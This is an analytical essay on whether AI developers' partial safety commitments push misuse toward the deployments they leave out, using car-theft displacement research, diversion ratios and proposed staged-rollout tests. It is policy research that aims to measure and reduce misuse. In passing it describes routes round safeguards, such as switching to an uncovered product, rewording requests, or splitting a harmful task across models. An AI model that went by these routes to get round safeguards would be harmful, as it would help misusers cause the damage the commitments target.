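# Do partial AI safety commitments displace misuse to the deployments they leave out?

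## What a partial safety commitment is and how misuse can respond

AI companies publish promises about how they will prevent harmful use of their models, but few of these promises cover everything a company offers. Suppose a developer runs nearly the same model in a public chatbot and in a programming interface on which other firms build their own software. It announces strong safeguards against help with cyberattacks in the chatbot and leaves the interface unchanged. The chatbot now refuses some people who used to get such help from it. They may drop the plan, or they may take the same request to the interface, in which case the developer has kept its promise and the attacks go ahead anyway. Every partial commitment raises the question of how often each of these happens and under what conditions. xAI's restrictions on its chatbot Grok brought that question into the news in January 2026.

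A safety commitment is a developer's public promise to apply stated safeguards, tests or limits to its AI systems. A safeguard is any measure that prevents or detects misuse, such as training the model to refuse, a classifier (a separate program that screens requests and answers), monitoring or identity checks. Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm or break the law, so a user who follows bad medical advice in good faith does not count. A deployment is one way a developer makes a model available, such as a product, a programming interface or a regional service, and a single model can have many. Coverage is the set of deployments the commitment applies to, and all other deployments are uncovered.

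A deployment that a commitment leaves out may still be protected, because the developer may run safeguards it never promised. The developer may also have good reasons for leaving a deployment out. For example, an old model may be too weak to do much harm, and a security researcher may need answers that the general public should not get.

### Where developers draw the line

A developer can limit a commitment by product or model version, by access tier or by jurisdiction. (An access tier is a class of users, such as free, paid, vetted or government users, that gets its own capabilities and safeguards.)

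The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* of 2023 is an early example of a safety commitment limited by model version. It lists promises that companies meant to keep until regulation on the same issues came into force. Where a promise mentioned particular models, it applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model" of the company. This limit affected most of the concrete promises: having testers attack new models to find dangerous behaviour, protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), rewarding outsiders who report flaws, labelling AI-generated audio and images, and reporting publicly on what a model can do. These promises excluded every model already on the market, including the company's best, and any later model less powerful than that one. The wording also leaves open whether "current" refers to the date of the pledge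 or to the date of each new release. If it refers to each new release, a company could launch a model slightly weaker than its flagship, and none of these promises would apply to it.

Current frameworks cover more, but they also leave things out. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the published frameworks of twelve companies. All twelve include measures against misuse of deployed models, and nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stricter measures begin. A threshold limits a framework's scope because the promise of strong safeguards covers only the models that reach it. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, updated in April 2025, requires "covered systems" that reach the level it calls High to have robust safeguards before release. OpenAI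 also moved persuasion out of that framework and deals with it through other rules, so a commitment can leave out kinds of harm as well as deployments.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has one of the wider scopes. The company promises regular risk reports on all its publicly deployed models. It includes internal models only when it judges that they could pose certain risks well beyond those it has already reported on. The policy deals only with catastrophic risks, and assessing all public models does not mean that every deployment has equal safeguards.

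The same policy limits its safeguards by access tier. Among the protections against chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic lists "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards". According to an October 2024 outline on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), the general public gets the standard safeguards. If a partner's work, such as safety testing, requires something else, the company checks how trustworthy the partner is and how beneficial the project would be. This vetting is supposed to make up for the relaxed safeguards. Whether it does depends on how good the vetting is and on whether the access stays with the people who passed it.

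A commitment can depend on jurisdiction when laws define which models it covers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 covers frontier models as defined by California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and "general-purpose models with systemic risk" under the European Union's AI Act. The EU's code of practice, which gives companies a way to meet the act's duties, concerns the second group. Companies that sign the code must sort each systemic risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Although the two laws determine which models the framework covers, OpenAI does not write that its safeguards stop at the border of California or the EU, so this is a milder case than a regional service with protections that users elsewhere do not get. OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power.

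The company also writes that it tailors its measures "to the capability of a model and its deployment", so protection routinely differs even among covered models. Commitments can also leave out use inside the companies. OpenAI applies the governance framework to internal deployments only "in some cases", and Anthropic, in its recommendations for the most capable systems, warns of internal tools "less restricted than product surfaces".

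### What a blocked misuser can do

A person whose request has failed can give up, or try again on the same deployment in the hope that the safeguard fails. They can move to another of the developer's deployments that the commitment does not cover. They can turn to an outside option, which is anything the developer does not control: another company's model, an open-weight model (one that people can download and run without the developer's supervision), or a method without AI. Or they can change their plan, either pursuing the same harm by another method or settling for a different harm.

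Several leading developers are possible outside options. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urged four of the nine leading developers it grades (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) to publish a full safety framework. The first three had published none at all. This is evidence about what developers have promised, but it does not establish that their models give dangerous help more readily, or that anyone has moved to them after a refusal elsewhere.

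Displacement here means misuse that moves elsewhere because a developer stopped it in a covered deployment. Criminologists have studied the same problem with burglar alarms and police patrols since at least the 1970s. *Defining Displacement*, a guide for police analysts from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, distinguishes five types. The counterparts in the last column of the table are analogies, not findings.

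| Type | What the offender changes | Nearest counterpart in AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | The place | Another deployment, or another developer's model |
| Temporal | The time | Waiting for a later release, or acting before a safeguard starts |
| Target | The kind of target | A victim with weaker defences |
| Tactical | The method | Another route to the same harm, with or without AI |
| Offence | The type of crime | A different harm, such as fraud instead of a break-in to a computer system |

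The comparison with crime prevention is imperfect because a burglar alarm protects the victim's house, while a safeguard on an AI model withholds a tool. Someone who moves from the chatbot to the interface keeps the same victim and plan and changes only where they get the tool. Controls on weapons or poisons are therefore a closer comparison than locks, although most of the research concerns locks, lighting and patrols.

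Tactical displacement, a change in method, can happen without any change of place. In *Examine displacement to other targets, tactics and crime types*, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing recounts that after British post offices put up barriers against robberies at the counter, some robbers tried sledgehammers, without much success. The AI equivalent is a misuser who stays with the covered product and rewords the request. If that works, the safeguard has failed on a product it covers, and extending it to other products would not have helped.

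A rise in misuse on an uncovered product is not always displacement. The Center uses "displacement" only for changes that offenders make so they can keep offending, and "replacement" for cases where new offenders step in. Someone who misuses the uncovered interface without ever having tried the chatbot has not been displaced.

Criminologists call displacement benign when the new crime is less serious, less frequent or less harmful to vulnerable people than the crime it replaces, and malign when the move makes matters worse. Displacement of AI misuse is benign if, for example, a person switches to a weaker model and botches the attack. It may be malign if the person switches to a capable model that nobody monitors, since the developer also loses its chance to notice the misuse.

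The opposite of displacement is diffusion of benefits, where misuse also falls beyond the protected targets. Police researchers have observed it in neighbouring streets, at hours without patrols and in types of crime that nobody was trying to prevent. How it could arise in AI is a matter of conjecture, but there are two conceivable routes. Misusers may overestimate the coverage and avoid products without the new safeguards, or the developer may ban an account caught misusing the covered product from all its services.

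### Determination or opportunity

One long-standing view is that determined offenders will always find another way. On this view, people are inventive and opportunities for crime are nearly unlimited, so blocking a crime in one place moves it to another. Critics of physical crime prevention added that many offenders are versatile and mobile, and argued that social or corrective measures would work better, though they would be more expensive and difficult. British steering-column locks lent this view some support, because they pushed thieves towards older cars. If the view holds for AI, a safeguard on the chatbot will achieve little while people can easily switch to an interface that lacks it.

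On the other view, most misuse depends on easy opportunity. In *Crime As Opportunity*, a mid-1970s study for the British Home Office, Mayhew, Clarke and colleagues pointed out that people give up all sorts of desired activities that take too much effort, and saw no reason why crime should be different. Their most striking example was suicide. Between 1963 and 1969 the suicide rate in Birmingham fell by 45 percent, from 122 to 67 per million inhabitants, almost entirely because far fewer people died from domestic gas after suppliers made it much less toxic. Violent suicides did not rise to offset the fall. Some people may have turned to drugs instead and survived because hospitals had become better at reviving them, so the figures could hide some displacement. Even so, suicide depended heavily on the means at hand, although most people attribute it to strong inner motives.

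The gas case is good evidence against the claim that people blocked from one method always switch to another. It is weaker evidence for partial commitments, because the household gas supply had changed and a person could not simply use an unprotected kitchen next door. The change resembles a developer safeguarding all its deployments, which leaves only options outside that developer.

Neither expectation always holds. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that Guerette and Bowers's review of crime prevention projects found displacement in 26 percent of the instances where evaluators had looked for it, and diffusion of benefits in 27 percent. These are shares of examinations, not of crimes, so they don't measure how much crime moved in each case.

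Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding Crime Displacement*, explained why displacement should occur in some cases and not others. They took a rational-choice perspective, in which offenders decide whether to commit a crime by weighing the gain against the effort and risk, usually in a hurry and with poor information. Each type of crime has "choice-structuring properties", the features that matter to a particular offender, such as the payoff, the danger of arrest and the skills required. When a barrier makes one crime harder, the offender compares the alternatives on these features. Displacement is likely if an alternative is similar, but many offenders will pass it up if it requires different skills, different associates or more tolerance for unpleasant acts.

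This makes displacement a question of how the options compare rather than one of human nature. Mayhew and colleagues had already made a similar distinction, using the example of a suburb where many households install alarms. Burglars may learn to disable alarms or pick the houses without them, which Mayhew and colleagues call specific displacement. They are unlikely to start robbing banks, which takes a team and carries far greater risks. Hesseling's *Displacement*, a review of the empirical literature, likewise describes offenders as most likely to switch when the other targets are familiar or share the properties of the old one. By this reasoning, displacement looks likely in the two-product case, because a second product with a similar model is about as close a substitute as a misuser could find.

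The account yields four conditions when applied to partial AI commitments. They are inferences from criminology, and a reader can check each one against a particular scope clause.

The first condition for displacement is visibility, since people can move only to a gap they know about. A commitment is public by definition, so a precise scope clause also shows which deployments it leaves out. Few misusers will read a governance framework, but they can hear about a gap from others or find it by trial and error.

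Some deployments are much harder to switch to than others. Switching between two products from the same company may only require opening another window, while running an open-weight model requires suitable hardware and some technical skill. A tier for vetted users may have weaker classifiers than the public product and still attract little displaced misuse, because applicants must first pass the vetting.

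How useful the remaining deployments are for misuse depends on which ones the commitment exempts. If it exempts only weaker models, misusers are left with a worse tool, and if that tool cannot do the job, harm falls even when every blocked person switches to it. But misusers may still be able to use the same model if the commitment exempts a product or a region.

Finally, motivation differs between misusers and between harms. Anthropic's policy reflects this by setting separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold for known weapons concerns individuals or groups with a basic technical education. The threshold for novel weapons concerns teams that have millions of dollars and include recent doctoral graduates, and for this threshold the company recommends safeguards that hold even against well-staffed attackers. Such a team has the resources to try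 each of a developer's deployments in turn, whereas someone who asked on impulse may stop at the first refusal.

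## Calculating and measuring displacement

A partial commitment can reduce harm even if many of the misusers it blocks move to alternatives, and it can fail even if very few move, provided those few are the most dangerous. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how many blocked misusers go to each alternative and how much harm they do there.

### The net effect of one blocked misuse

Suppose a safeguard stops one misuse in the covered deployment that would have done an amount of harm H. If nobody ever switched, total harm would fall by H. But some blocked misusers carry on elsewhere, and the harm they do there has to go back into the sum. For each destination, that harm is the diversion share d (the fraction of blocked misuse that moves there) times the harm h that a misuse does there. The net effect per blocked misuse is therefore

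change in harm = −H + d₁h₁ + d₂h₂ + …

with one added term for each destination. People who give up add nothing. For example, if 60 percent of the blocked misusers switch to a weaker model that lets them do half as much harm, and the rest stop, the change is −1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.7 in units of H. The safeguard keeps 70 percent of its effect.

Partial coverage increases harm only if the added terms together exceed H. Since the diversion shares cannot add up to more than one, this requires at least one destination where a misuse does more harm than it would have done in the covered deployment. If every blocked misuser moves to an equally harmful alternative, the total harm stays the same. So anyone who claims that a partial commitment is worse than none has to identify a more harmful destination and explain why it is worse. The model there might be more capable, or the misuse might go on for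 longer because nobody monitors it.

The formula accounts only for displacement. Including diffusion of benefits would subtract a further term, and including publicity that draws new misusers to the uncovered deployment would add one. It also omits the inconvenience to legitimate users, which can outweigh a safeguard's reduction in misuse.

Police analysts do the same calculation with numbers of crimes. In a guide to analysing displacement, the US Justice Department's COPS Office describes a hypothetical project that cuts crime in its target area from 200 to 100. Crime rises from 100 to 150 in one nearby area and falls from 75 to 50 in another, so the net effect is 75 fewer crimes. The project displaced some crime to the first nearby area but also reduced crime in the second, so an evaluator who looked at only one of them would have got the total wrong.

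### Estimating where people go

Economists call the diversion share a diversion ratio. *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios* (Conlon and Mortimer, 2021) defines it as the fraction of consumers leaving a product after a price increase who switch to a particular substitute. Competition authorities use it to judge mergers, because two firms whose customers readily switch between them have more room to raise prices once they merge.

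When the authorities lack data on switching, they seem to assume that customers spread over the remaining products in proportion to market shares. The simplest standard model of choice, the logit model, has the same consequence. If a fraction s of all people choose each option, the diversion share from option j to option k is

d = sₖ / (1 − sⱼ)

where "doing nothing" counts as one of the options.

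An invented example shows what this rule implies for a partial commitment. Of 1,000 would-be misusers, 500 use the covered deployment, 200 use the uncovered one, 200 use an outside option and 100 do nothing. The developer then adds a safeguard that blocks all 500 in the covered deployment. The table shows the result under the proportional rule and under a second assumption, that the uncovered deployment is nearly identical to the covered one.

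| | Before | After, proportional rule | After, near twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered deployment | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncovered deployment | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| Outside option | 200 | 400 | 250 |
| No misuse | 100 | 200 | 150 |
| Active misusers, total | 900 | 800 | 850 |
| Active misusers at the developer | 700 | 400 | 600 |

Under the proportional rule, 200 of the 500 blocked misusers move to the uncovered deployment, 200 move outside the developer's services, and 100 stop. If misusers do equal harm everywhere, the safeguard has helped, because the total number of active misusers has fallen by 11 percent, from 900 to 800. The developer's own figures look much better, because its services have 300 fewer misusers, a fall of 43 percent.

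Suppose instead that a misuser does u times as much harm in the uncovered deployment as in the covered one, and the same harm with the outside option as in the covered one. The change in harm per blocked misuser is then −1 + 0.4u + 0.4, so total harm rises only if the uncovered deployment is more than 1.5 times as harmful per misuser. If it runs a weaker model and is half as harmful, the safeguard keeps 40 percent of its effect.

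### Why a near twin breaks the rule

The proportional rule ignores how similar the options are. *Discussion of modeling assumptions*, part of a text on the theory of choice, gives the example of a traveller who can take a car, a red bus or a blue bus, where the two buses offer the same service. Suppose half of travellers drive and a quarter take each bus. If the red bus stops running, the rule implies that two thirds of its passengers will start driving, because twice as many people drive as take the blue bus. In reality, nearly all of them would take the blue bus.

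Two products that run the same model are much like the two buses. In the last column of the table, 400 of the blocked 500 move to the uncovered deployment, 50 go outside and 50 stop, so the total falls by half as much as the proportional rule predicted. The commitment also starts to backfire at a lower value of u, because the change is now −1 + 0.8u + 0.1, which is positive once u exceeds about 1.13. However, an uncovered product that runs the same model may be no more harmful than the covered one, in which case the commitment barely reduces harm but doesn't increase it.

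The rule can fail for the whole population even if it holds for each misuser, because misusers have different preferences. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 strongly prefer this developer's model. Of these, 450 use the covered deployment, 130 the uncovered one, 10 an outside option and 10 nothing. When the safeguard blocks the 450, they split among the other three options in the ratio 130 to 10 to 10, so 390 move to the uncovered deployment. Of the other 400 misusers, 50 use the covered deployment, 70 the uncovered one, 190 an outside option and 90 nothing. When the safeguard blocks these 50, 10 move to the uncovered deployment. In total, 400 people move there, but applying the rule to the whole population predicts 200.

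This is why economists usually prefer models in which tastes vary. Conlon and Mortimer tested a common shortcut that puts all the products into a single group of substitutes. It estimated fairly well how many customers would buy none of them, but it underestimated how many would switch to the closest substitutes. An analyst who used it for AI misuse could get the number of people who stop about right and still underestimate how many move to the developer's own uncovered product.

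Conlon and Mortimer also show that the diversion share depends on which consumers leave. Each consumer ranks the substitutes the same way whether the original product becomes more expensive, gets worse or disappears, but these changes drive away different consumers. In one set of car data, Conlon and Mortimer compared the second choices of all of a car's buyers with the choices of those who would leave after a small price increase. The second-choice figures understated the share who would buy no car by around 30 percent.

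The share of misuse that moves elsewhere probably depends on how strict the safeguard is. A mild safeguard mostly turns away people who were not very committed, and many of them may stop. A strict one also blocks more committed people, who may be more willing to try another deployment. The share measured after a mild safeguard may therefore not hold for a strict one.

### Starting from effort

Another way to estimate how many people give up is to estimate how much work they will put in. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes this calculation for a hypothetical developer. The developer pays testers to try to obtain harmful answers from a safeguarded assistant and records how long they take. It then combines these times with experts' estimates of how long novices will try before giving up and how likely they are to succeed after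 a given amount of work. A novice is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The result is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk if the developer had never released it.

The calculation deals with a single assistant. When a developer has several deployments, a misuser can take whichever open route requires the least effort. Suppose getting harmful help from the covered product would take 40 hours, while finding the uncovered one and getting the same help there would take two. The safeguard then stops only those who would give up within two hours. Making it twice as strong would change almost nothing, because hardly anyone was going to spend the 40 hours anyway.

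The choice of baseline also affects the result. If the developer counts its own uncovered product as part of the risk that would exist anyway, the covered product will seem to add almost no risk. That may be true of the covered product, but the calculation omits the harm done through the uncovered one. The developer can avoid this by calculating the risk of all its deployments together and comparing it with the risk if it offered none of them.

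All these calculations assign each misuse to a single deployment. But researchers have found that people can divide a harmful task among several models, so one misuse may involve both covered and uncovered models.

### Counts and harm

The calculations so far assume that every misuser in a given deployment does the same amount of harm. Real misusers differ enormously, and an average can hide the few who do most of the harm. Suppose a tenth of the blocked misusers would have caused nine tenths of the harm, and anyone who moves to another deployment does as much harm there as they would have done before. If only that tenth move, displacement is 10 percent by count and 90 percent by harm. If that tenth stop and the rest move, displacement is 90 percent by count and 10 percent by harm.

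There is some reason to fear the first pattern, because the most harmful misusers are often the best equipped and so have the most alternatives. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a theoretical preprint on whether developers should release model weights, builds a model on this difference in alternatives. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, can steal an AI model, buy access through intermediaries or use a comparable foreign one. Opportunistic misusers mostly lack these options, and their number depends on how easy access is.

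In Commey's model, a sophisticated adversary without access finds an adequate substitute after a random delay. The baseline rate is 0.95 a year, or an average wait of about 1.05 years. The probability of having a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−0.95t), so about 61 percent of such adversaries have one after one year and about 94 percent after three. For opportunistic misusers the rate may be close to zero, in which case a restriction on them keeps nearly all its effect.

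Commey chose these rates for illustration and did not measure them. Still, the model shows that displacement takes time, which a single diversion share obscures. The same safeguard might have displaced few sophisticated misusers after a month and most of them after three years. Its value against them then lies in the delay, and how much the delay is worth depends on what defenders do with it. Commey points out that defenders may be waiting for the same capability. In the baseline, they wait about 1.43 years on average, longer than the adversaries do.

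The COPS Office advises analysts to measure the volume of displaced crime first, then its severity and the harm to victims, including financial losses and whether a few people bear most of the damage.

An evaluator can also weight each type of crime by its harm. Wheeler (2020), in *Amending the WDD test to incorporate harm weights*, discusses this for the weighted displacement difference, a statistic that adds up changes in the number of crimes after allowing for trends in comparison areas. He prefers to weight the actual decreases in crime and suspects that ratios of crime rates are a step too far removed. Suppose an attempted fraud has a weight of 1 and a computer break-in has a weight of 50. A safeguard that prevents 40 frauds but displaces one misuser into a break-in then increases weighted harm by 10. The result depends heavily on the weights, so an evaluator should choose them before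 seeing the data. One or two serious cases can also determine the result, so chance is a bigger problem than with simple counts.

### The weighted displacement quotient

Criminologists have a standard way to express how much of a gain moved next door. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, introduced the weighted displacement quotient, or WDQ, in work on household burglary. It compares a protected area P, a neighbouring area N to which crime might move, and a control area C that the measure does not affect. With 0 for the period before the measure and 1 for the period after it,

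WDQ = (N₁/C₁ − N₀/C₀) / (P₁/C₁ − P₀/C₀)

The numerator is the change in the ratio of crime in the neighbouring area to crime in the control area. The denominator is the same change for the protected area. Dividing by crime in the control area removes general trends, so a nationwide fall in burglary doesn't count as a success for the local project.

Suppose crime falls from 1,000 to 600 in the protected area and rises from 400 to 500 in the neighbouring area, while the control area stays at 10,000. The numerator is 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01 and the denominator is 0.06 − 0.10 = −0.04, so the quotient is −0.25. This means that a quarter of the reduction, 100 of 400 crimes, moved to the neighbouring area, and the project prevented the other 300.

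A value between 0 and −1 means that displacement offset part of the gain, and a value below −1 means that displacement exceeded the gain. A positive value indicates diffusion of benefits. These interpretations hold only if crime fell in the protected area relative to the control area. If crime rose in both the protected and neighbouring areas, the quotient is also positive, although nobody has benefited. The COPS Office therefore sees no need to look for displacement when a project has not reduced crime in its target area.

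The guide works through a real project in Lancashire, England, which dealt with crime in a neighbourhood of mostly rented homes. Crime fell from 207 to 110 in the target area and from 178 to 157 in the surrounding zone, while it rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. These figures give a WDQ of about 0.26, a moderate diffusion of benefits. The guide prints 0.411, which does not follow from its numbers, but its separate estimate of the total effect, about 131 crimes prevented, is correct.

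Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*, applied the method to the rebuilding of five housing sites in Milwaukee and Washington, D.C. She drew two rings around each area, the first extending 1,000 feet and the second another 1,000, to see how far any effect reached. The Washington sites consistently showed diffusion, while some of the Milwaukee figures pointed to displacement. Cahill warns that the results are descriptive. The quotient can suggest that displacement happened, but it doesn't establish its absolute size.

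Bowers and Johnson raise several cautions, including how far changes in the surrounding area can be attributed to the project and how much the result depends on the control area. The worked example shows how serious the second problem can be. If the protected and neighbouring figures stay the same but crime in the control area falls from 10,000 to 8,000, the quotient drops from −0.25 to −0.9. Crime was falling anyway, so the project deserves less credit for the drop in the protected area, and the rise in the neighbouring area looks much worse.

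The quotient also comes without a margin of error. For rare and independent events, the typical random error in the difference between two counts is about the square root of their sum. A rise from 400 to 500 has an error of about 30 and is unlikely to be chance, whereas a rise from 4 to 5 has an error of 3 and could easily be chance. The worst kinds of AI misuse are also the rarest, so this problem affects them most.

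### What a single company can see

Police can count burglaries on both sides of a boundary because victims report them wherever they live. Similarly, the Mexican estimate for LoJack, a hidden tracking device for cars, drew on records of thefts of both protected and unprotected cars. There is no comparable record of AI misuse across companies. A laboratory can see that an account has stopped sending harmful requests, but not whether its owner has given up or gone to another company.

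The developer can at least check its own other deployments. In the invented example, a company with perfect monitoring would see 500 misusers disappear from the covered deployment and 200 appear in the uncovered one. The other 300 have either stopped or moved outside the company, so it can conclude only that the number of active misusers has fallen by between 0 and 300. In the near-twin case, where 400 appear in the uncovered deployment, the range narrows to between 0 and 100. Internal data can therefore show that a commitment has achieved little, but can't prove that one has worked.

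Monitoring is often weaker where a commitment does not apply. Suppose the company detects half the misusers in the covered deployment and a tenth of those in the uncovered one. Before the safeguard, it knows of 250 in the covered deployment and 20 in the uncovered one. Afterwards, it knows of none in the covered deployment and 40 in the uncovered one. It would calculate that 8 percent (20 of 250) had moved, but the true share under the proportional rule is 40 percent.

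Better detection causes the opposite error. If nobody moves but the company starts catching 30% of the 200 misusers in the uncovered deployment instead of 10%, known cases rise from 20 to 60, which looks just like displacement. A company that introduces a safeguard may well tighten its monitoring in the same month, so the two errors can occur together. Collecting more cases does not fix this, because even a large collection, such as the 832 banned accounts that Anthropic studied, covers only people the company caught.

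A suitable control is also hard to find. It should be similar enough to the covered deployment to follow the same trends, but displaced misusers should not move there. The most similar deployment is also the one they are most likely to move to. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing illustrates this problem with a campaign against purse theft from women over 60 in a shopping centre. If the evaluator compares them with women aged 45 to 59, and the thieves have switched to that younger group, purse theft will seem to be rising generally and the campaign will look more successful than it was.

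In the burglary example, this mistake would more than double the estimate of crimes prevented. An evaluator who used the neighbouring area as the control would see crime there rise by a quarter, from 400 to 500, and would expect the same rise in the protected area without the project. That would have meant 1,250 crimes there. The actual number was 600, so the project would seem to have prevented 650. It in fact prevented 400 in the protected area, or 300 after subtracting the 100 crimes that moved, so the evaluator would have counted displacement as evidence that the project worked.

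The group in which researchers look for displaced misusers also has to be about the right size. The COPS Office warns that displaced crime can go unnoticed when the area studied is too large. Two hundred displaced misusers would double the number on an uncovered product that had 200 known misusers, but they would add only 0.2 percent to 100,000 people already misusing open-weight models, even if anyone could count them.

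### A workable test

*Measuring immediate spatial displacement* argues that conventional studies are weak at detecting displacement, partly because their designers try to make the main effect as easy to see as possible. It examines this problem using the Minneapolis Hot Spots Experiment, a trial of police patrols, and calls for studies designed specifically to track displacement.

*Diversion and the Use of Second-Choice Data* (Conlon, Mortimer and Sarkis, 2022) lists several ways economists learn what people would choose instead of their first choice, including customer surveys, ranked lists and A/B tests, in which a company shows different search results to different customers. Misusers are unlikely to answer a survey honestly, so experiments are a better model for measuring displaced misuse.

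In the simplest design, the developer would introduce a safeguard in stages and choose at random who gets it first. A company that cannot equip all its deployments at once has to pick an order anyway, so this need not mean withholding protection for the sake of research. The developer should not assign individual accounts, because someone whose account falls into the early group could open another that lands in the late group, which would distort the comparison as it did in the purse study. It is safer to assign larger units, such as whole applications that other firms have built on the developer's model through a programming interface.

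Misusers can still move between applications, and a good design uses this movement to measure displacement. The developer could divide its applications into separate markets, for example by language, and protect a fifth of the applications in some markets and four fifths in others. If blocked misusers move to unprotected applications, misuse of those applications should rise more in the markets where protection is more widespread. A few markets with no new safeguards would be the comparison group. The design fails if people can easily move between markets, so the developer would have to check for that first.

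Monitoring must be equally good in the protected and unprotected applications, and it must start well before the safeguard does. The developer could run the same classifier everywhere, having it block flagged requests in the protected applications and only record them in the others. If the developer improves the classifier during the test, it should run the new version on stored traffic from before the change, so that it counts misuse the same way in both periods. Human reviewers could check a random sample of unflagged requests from both groups of applications to estimate how much misuse the classifier misses. Recording the most dangerous requests without blocking them would be hard to justify, so the test suits frequent and less serious misuse.

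None of this would reveal which users leave the company's service. To find out, developers would have to share data on banned accounts, for example by exchanging scrambled versions of payment details or telephone numbers. Each company could then check whether people banned by another soon opened accounts with it, or began to send harmful requests from accounts they already had. Because many people use several AI services, the useful figure is the increase after a ban, compared with similar accounts not yet banned. This figure would be a minimum, because people who expect a ban can use different details. It would also be better evidence about bans than about refusals, because somebody who has lost an account has a stronger reason to leave than somebody who has met one refusal.

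Privacy law may restrict such exchanges, and a false match could cause an innocent customer to lose an account. An independent body that receives the scrambled data and publishes only totals would reduce both problems, but it still couldn't detect users who switched to an open-weight model on a private computer. To find this displacement, researchers would have to examine reported harms, such as frauds or break-ins, and establish which tools the offenders had used.

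The developer should also write down in advance where it expects misusers to go. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing recommends imagining the most likely forms of displacement before choosing a response, so that analysts can measure and possibly prevent them. The test also has to run long enough to detect displacement that may emerge gradually. The COPS Office notes that most evaluations of crime prevention follow events for less than two years. AI developers release new models so often that a two-year test would cover several generations, and the groups would have to receive each new model at the same time.

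The last limit is that rare kinds of misuse produce too few known cases to measure displacement. If the uncovered deployment goes from 200 misusers to 400 and the developer detects a tenth of them, the known cases rise from 20 to 40. The random error in that difference is about 8, so the rise is detectable. For a kind of misuse a tenth as common, the known cases rise from 2 to 4, which could easily be chance. Attempts to build biological weapons are presumably far rarer still, and no staged introduction will produce enough of them to compare. For these, a developer has to rely on estimates of effort like those of Clymer and colleagues, and should have its testers try every deployment it offers, including the ones its commitment leaves out.

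## Evidence from car theft and crime prevention

Displacement is easier to study in car theft than in AI misuse. Insurers require owners to report a missing car before claiming for it, so the police hear of nearly every case, and vehicle registers show how many cars of each age are on the road. Governments and manufacturers have also introduced some protections only for new cars and others for old cars as well, and thieves could recognise the protected cars in some cases but not in others. Researchers can therefore study separately how displacement depends on the share of cars that are protected and on whether thieves can tell which ones they are.

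### Steering locks in Britain and West Germany

A steering column lock stops the steering wheel from turning after the driver removes the key. In Britain, the Home Office persuaded manufacturers to fit one, or an equivalent device, to every new car from January 1971. The agreement was voluntary and did not cover cars already on the road.

Mayhew and colleagues measured its effect by sampling London police records. At each of 23 main police stations, they took the last 20 cars recorded as stolen (or all of them, if there were fewer) and the last 20 recorded as taken without permission, first for 1969 and then for 1973. Cars up to three years old fell from 20.9 percent of the sample in 1969 to 5.1 percent in 1973, even though their share of cars on the road had risen slightly. New motorcycles and commercial vehicles, which had no comparable protection, showed no such improvement. Mayhew and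 colleagues estimated from the sample that the risk to a new car had fallen to about a third of its 1969 level, while the risk to an older car had nearly doubled.

They concluded that the locks had probably redirected some thieves to older cars. That is plausible, because about 1.2 million cars without locks remained in London, but the numbers do not show how many thieves switched. Car theft was rising quickly anyway. London had some 80 percent more thefts and unauthorised takings of vehicles in 1974 than in 1970, and the estimated risks imply that thefts per car, old and new together, rose by about half between 1969 and 1973. The sample is consistent with two extremes. If every thief whom a lock stopped took an older car instead, the locks left the total unchanged, and theft would have risen by about half without them too. If none of these thieves switched, the near doubling for older cars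 was the general trend, and the locks spared new cars from it.

West Germany required locks on old vehicles as well. According to Webb's *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (1994), the rule applied to new cars and motorcycles from July 1961, and those already on the road had to comply by the end of June 1962. (Mayhew and colleagues date the requirement to 1963, the first full year in which all cars had the locks.) Motor vehicle thefts were 20 percent lower in 1963 than in 1960. In Britain, thefts were 42 percent higher in 1973 than in 1969.

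This contrast suggests that it matters whether a measure covers all cars or only some, but the German evidence is weaker than it once looked. Mayhew and colleagues reported that car theft fell by 62 percent. Webb explains that the earlier figures included motorcycles and the later ones did not. The German police did not count car thefts separately before 1963, so nobody knows how large the immediate effect on cars was.

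Even the German rule had gaps. It exempted slow mopeds, and the locks on larger machines were easier to break than those in cars. A thief could also lift the front wheel and push the machine away. By 1980 mopeds and motorcycles accounted for 70 percent of all vehicle thefts. Then a law requiring riders to wear helmets made it harder to steal a motorcycle on impulse. Thefts fell by around 100,000 within six years, according to *Reducing criminal opportunity*, a Home Office study of vehicle security by Morgan, Shaw and colleagues (2016). Webb saw no return to car theft. Morgan and colleagues mention some evidence of a shift to cars, and possibly to bicycles, but the shift was too small to offset the fall.

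Mayhew and colleagues expected Britain to benefit later, once cars without locks became scarce. In 1973 thieves took one in 32 of London's unprotected cars. By 1980, when about 81 percent of cars would have locks, thieves would have to take one in 13 of the unprotected cars to keep the number of thefts the same. The forecast was only partly right, as Webb found that the rate of vehicle theft in England and Wales leveled off but did not fall. Between 1980 and 1990 it rose by about a fifth, while thefts of property from vehicles doubled. A growing share of stolen vehicles was never recovered, which suggests that the locks did more to stop people who wanted a ride home than people who sold stolen cars.

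### Immobilisers and the share of cars with protection

An electronic immobiliser stops a car from starting without the right key. Immobilisers went on sale around 1990, and EU law required them in all new passenger cars from October 1998.

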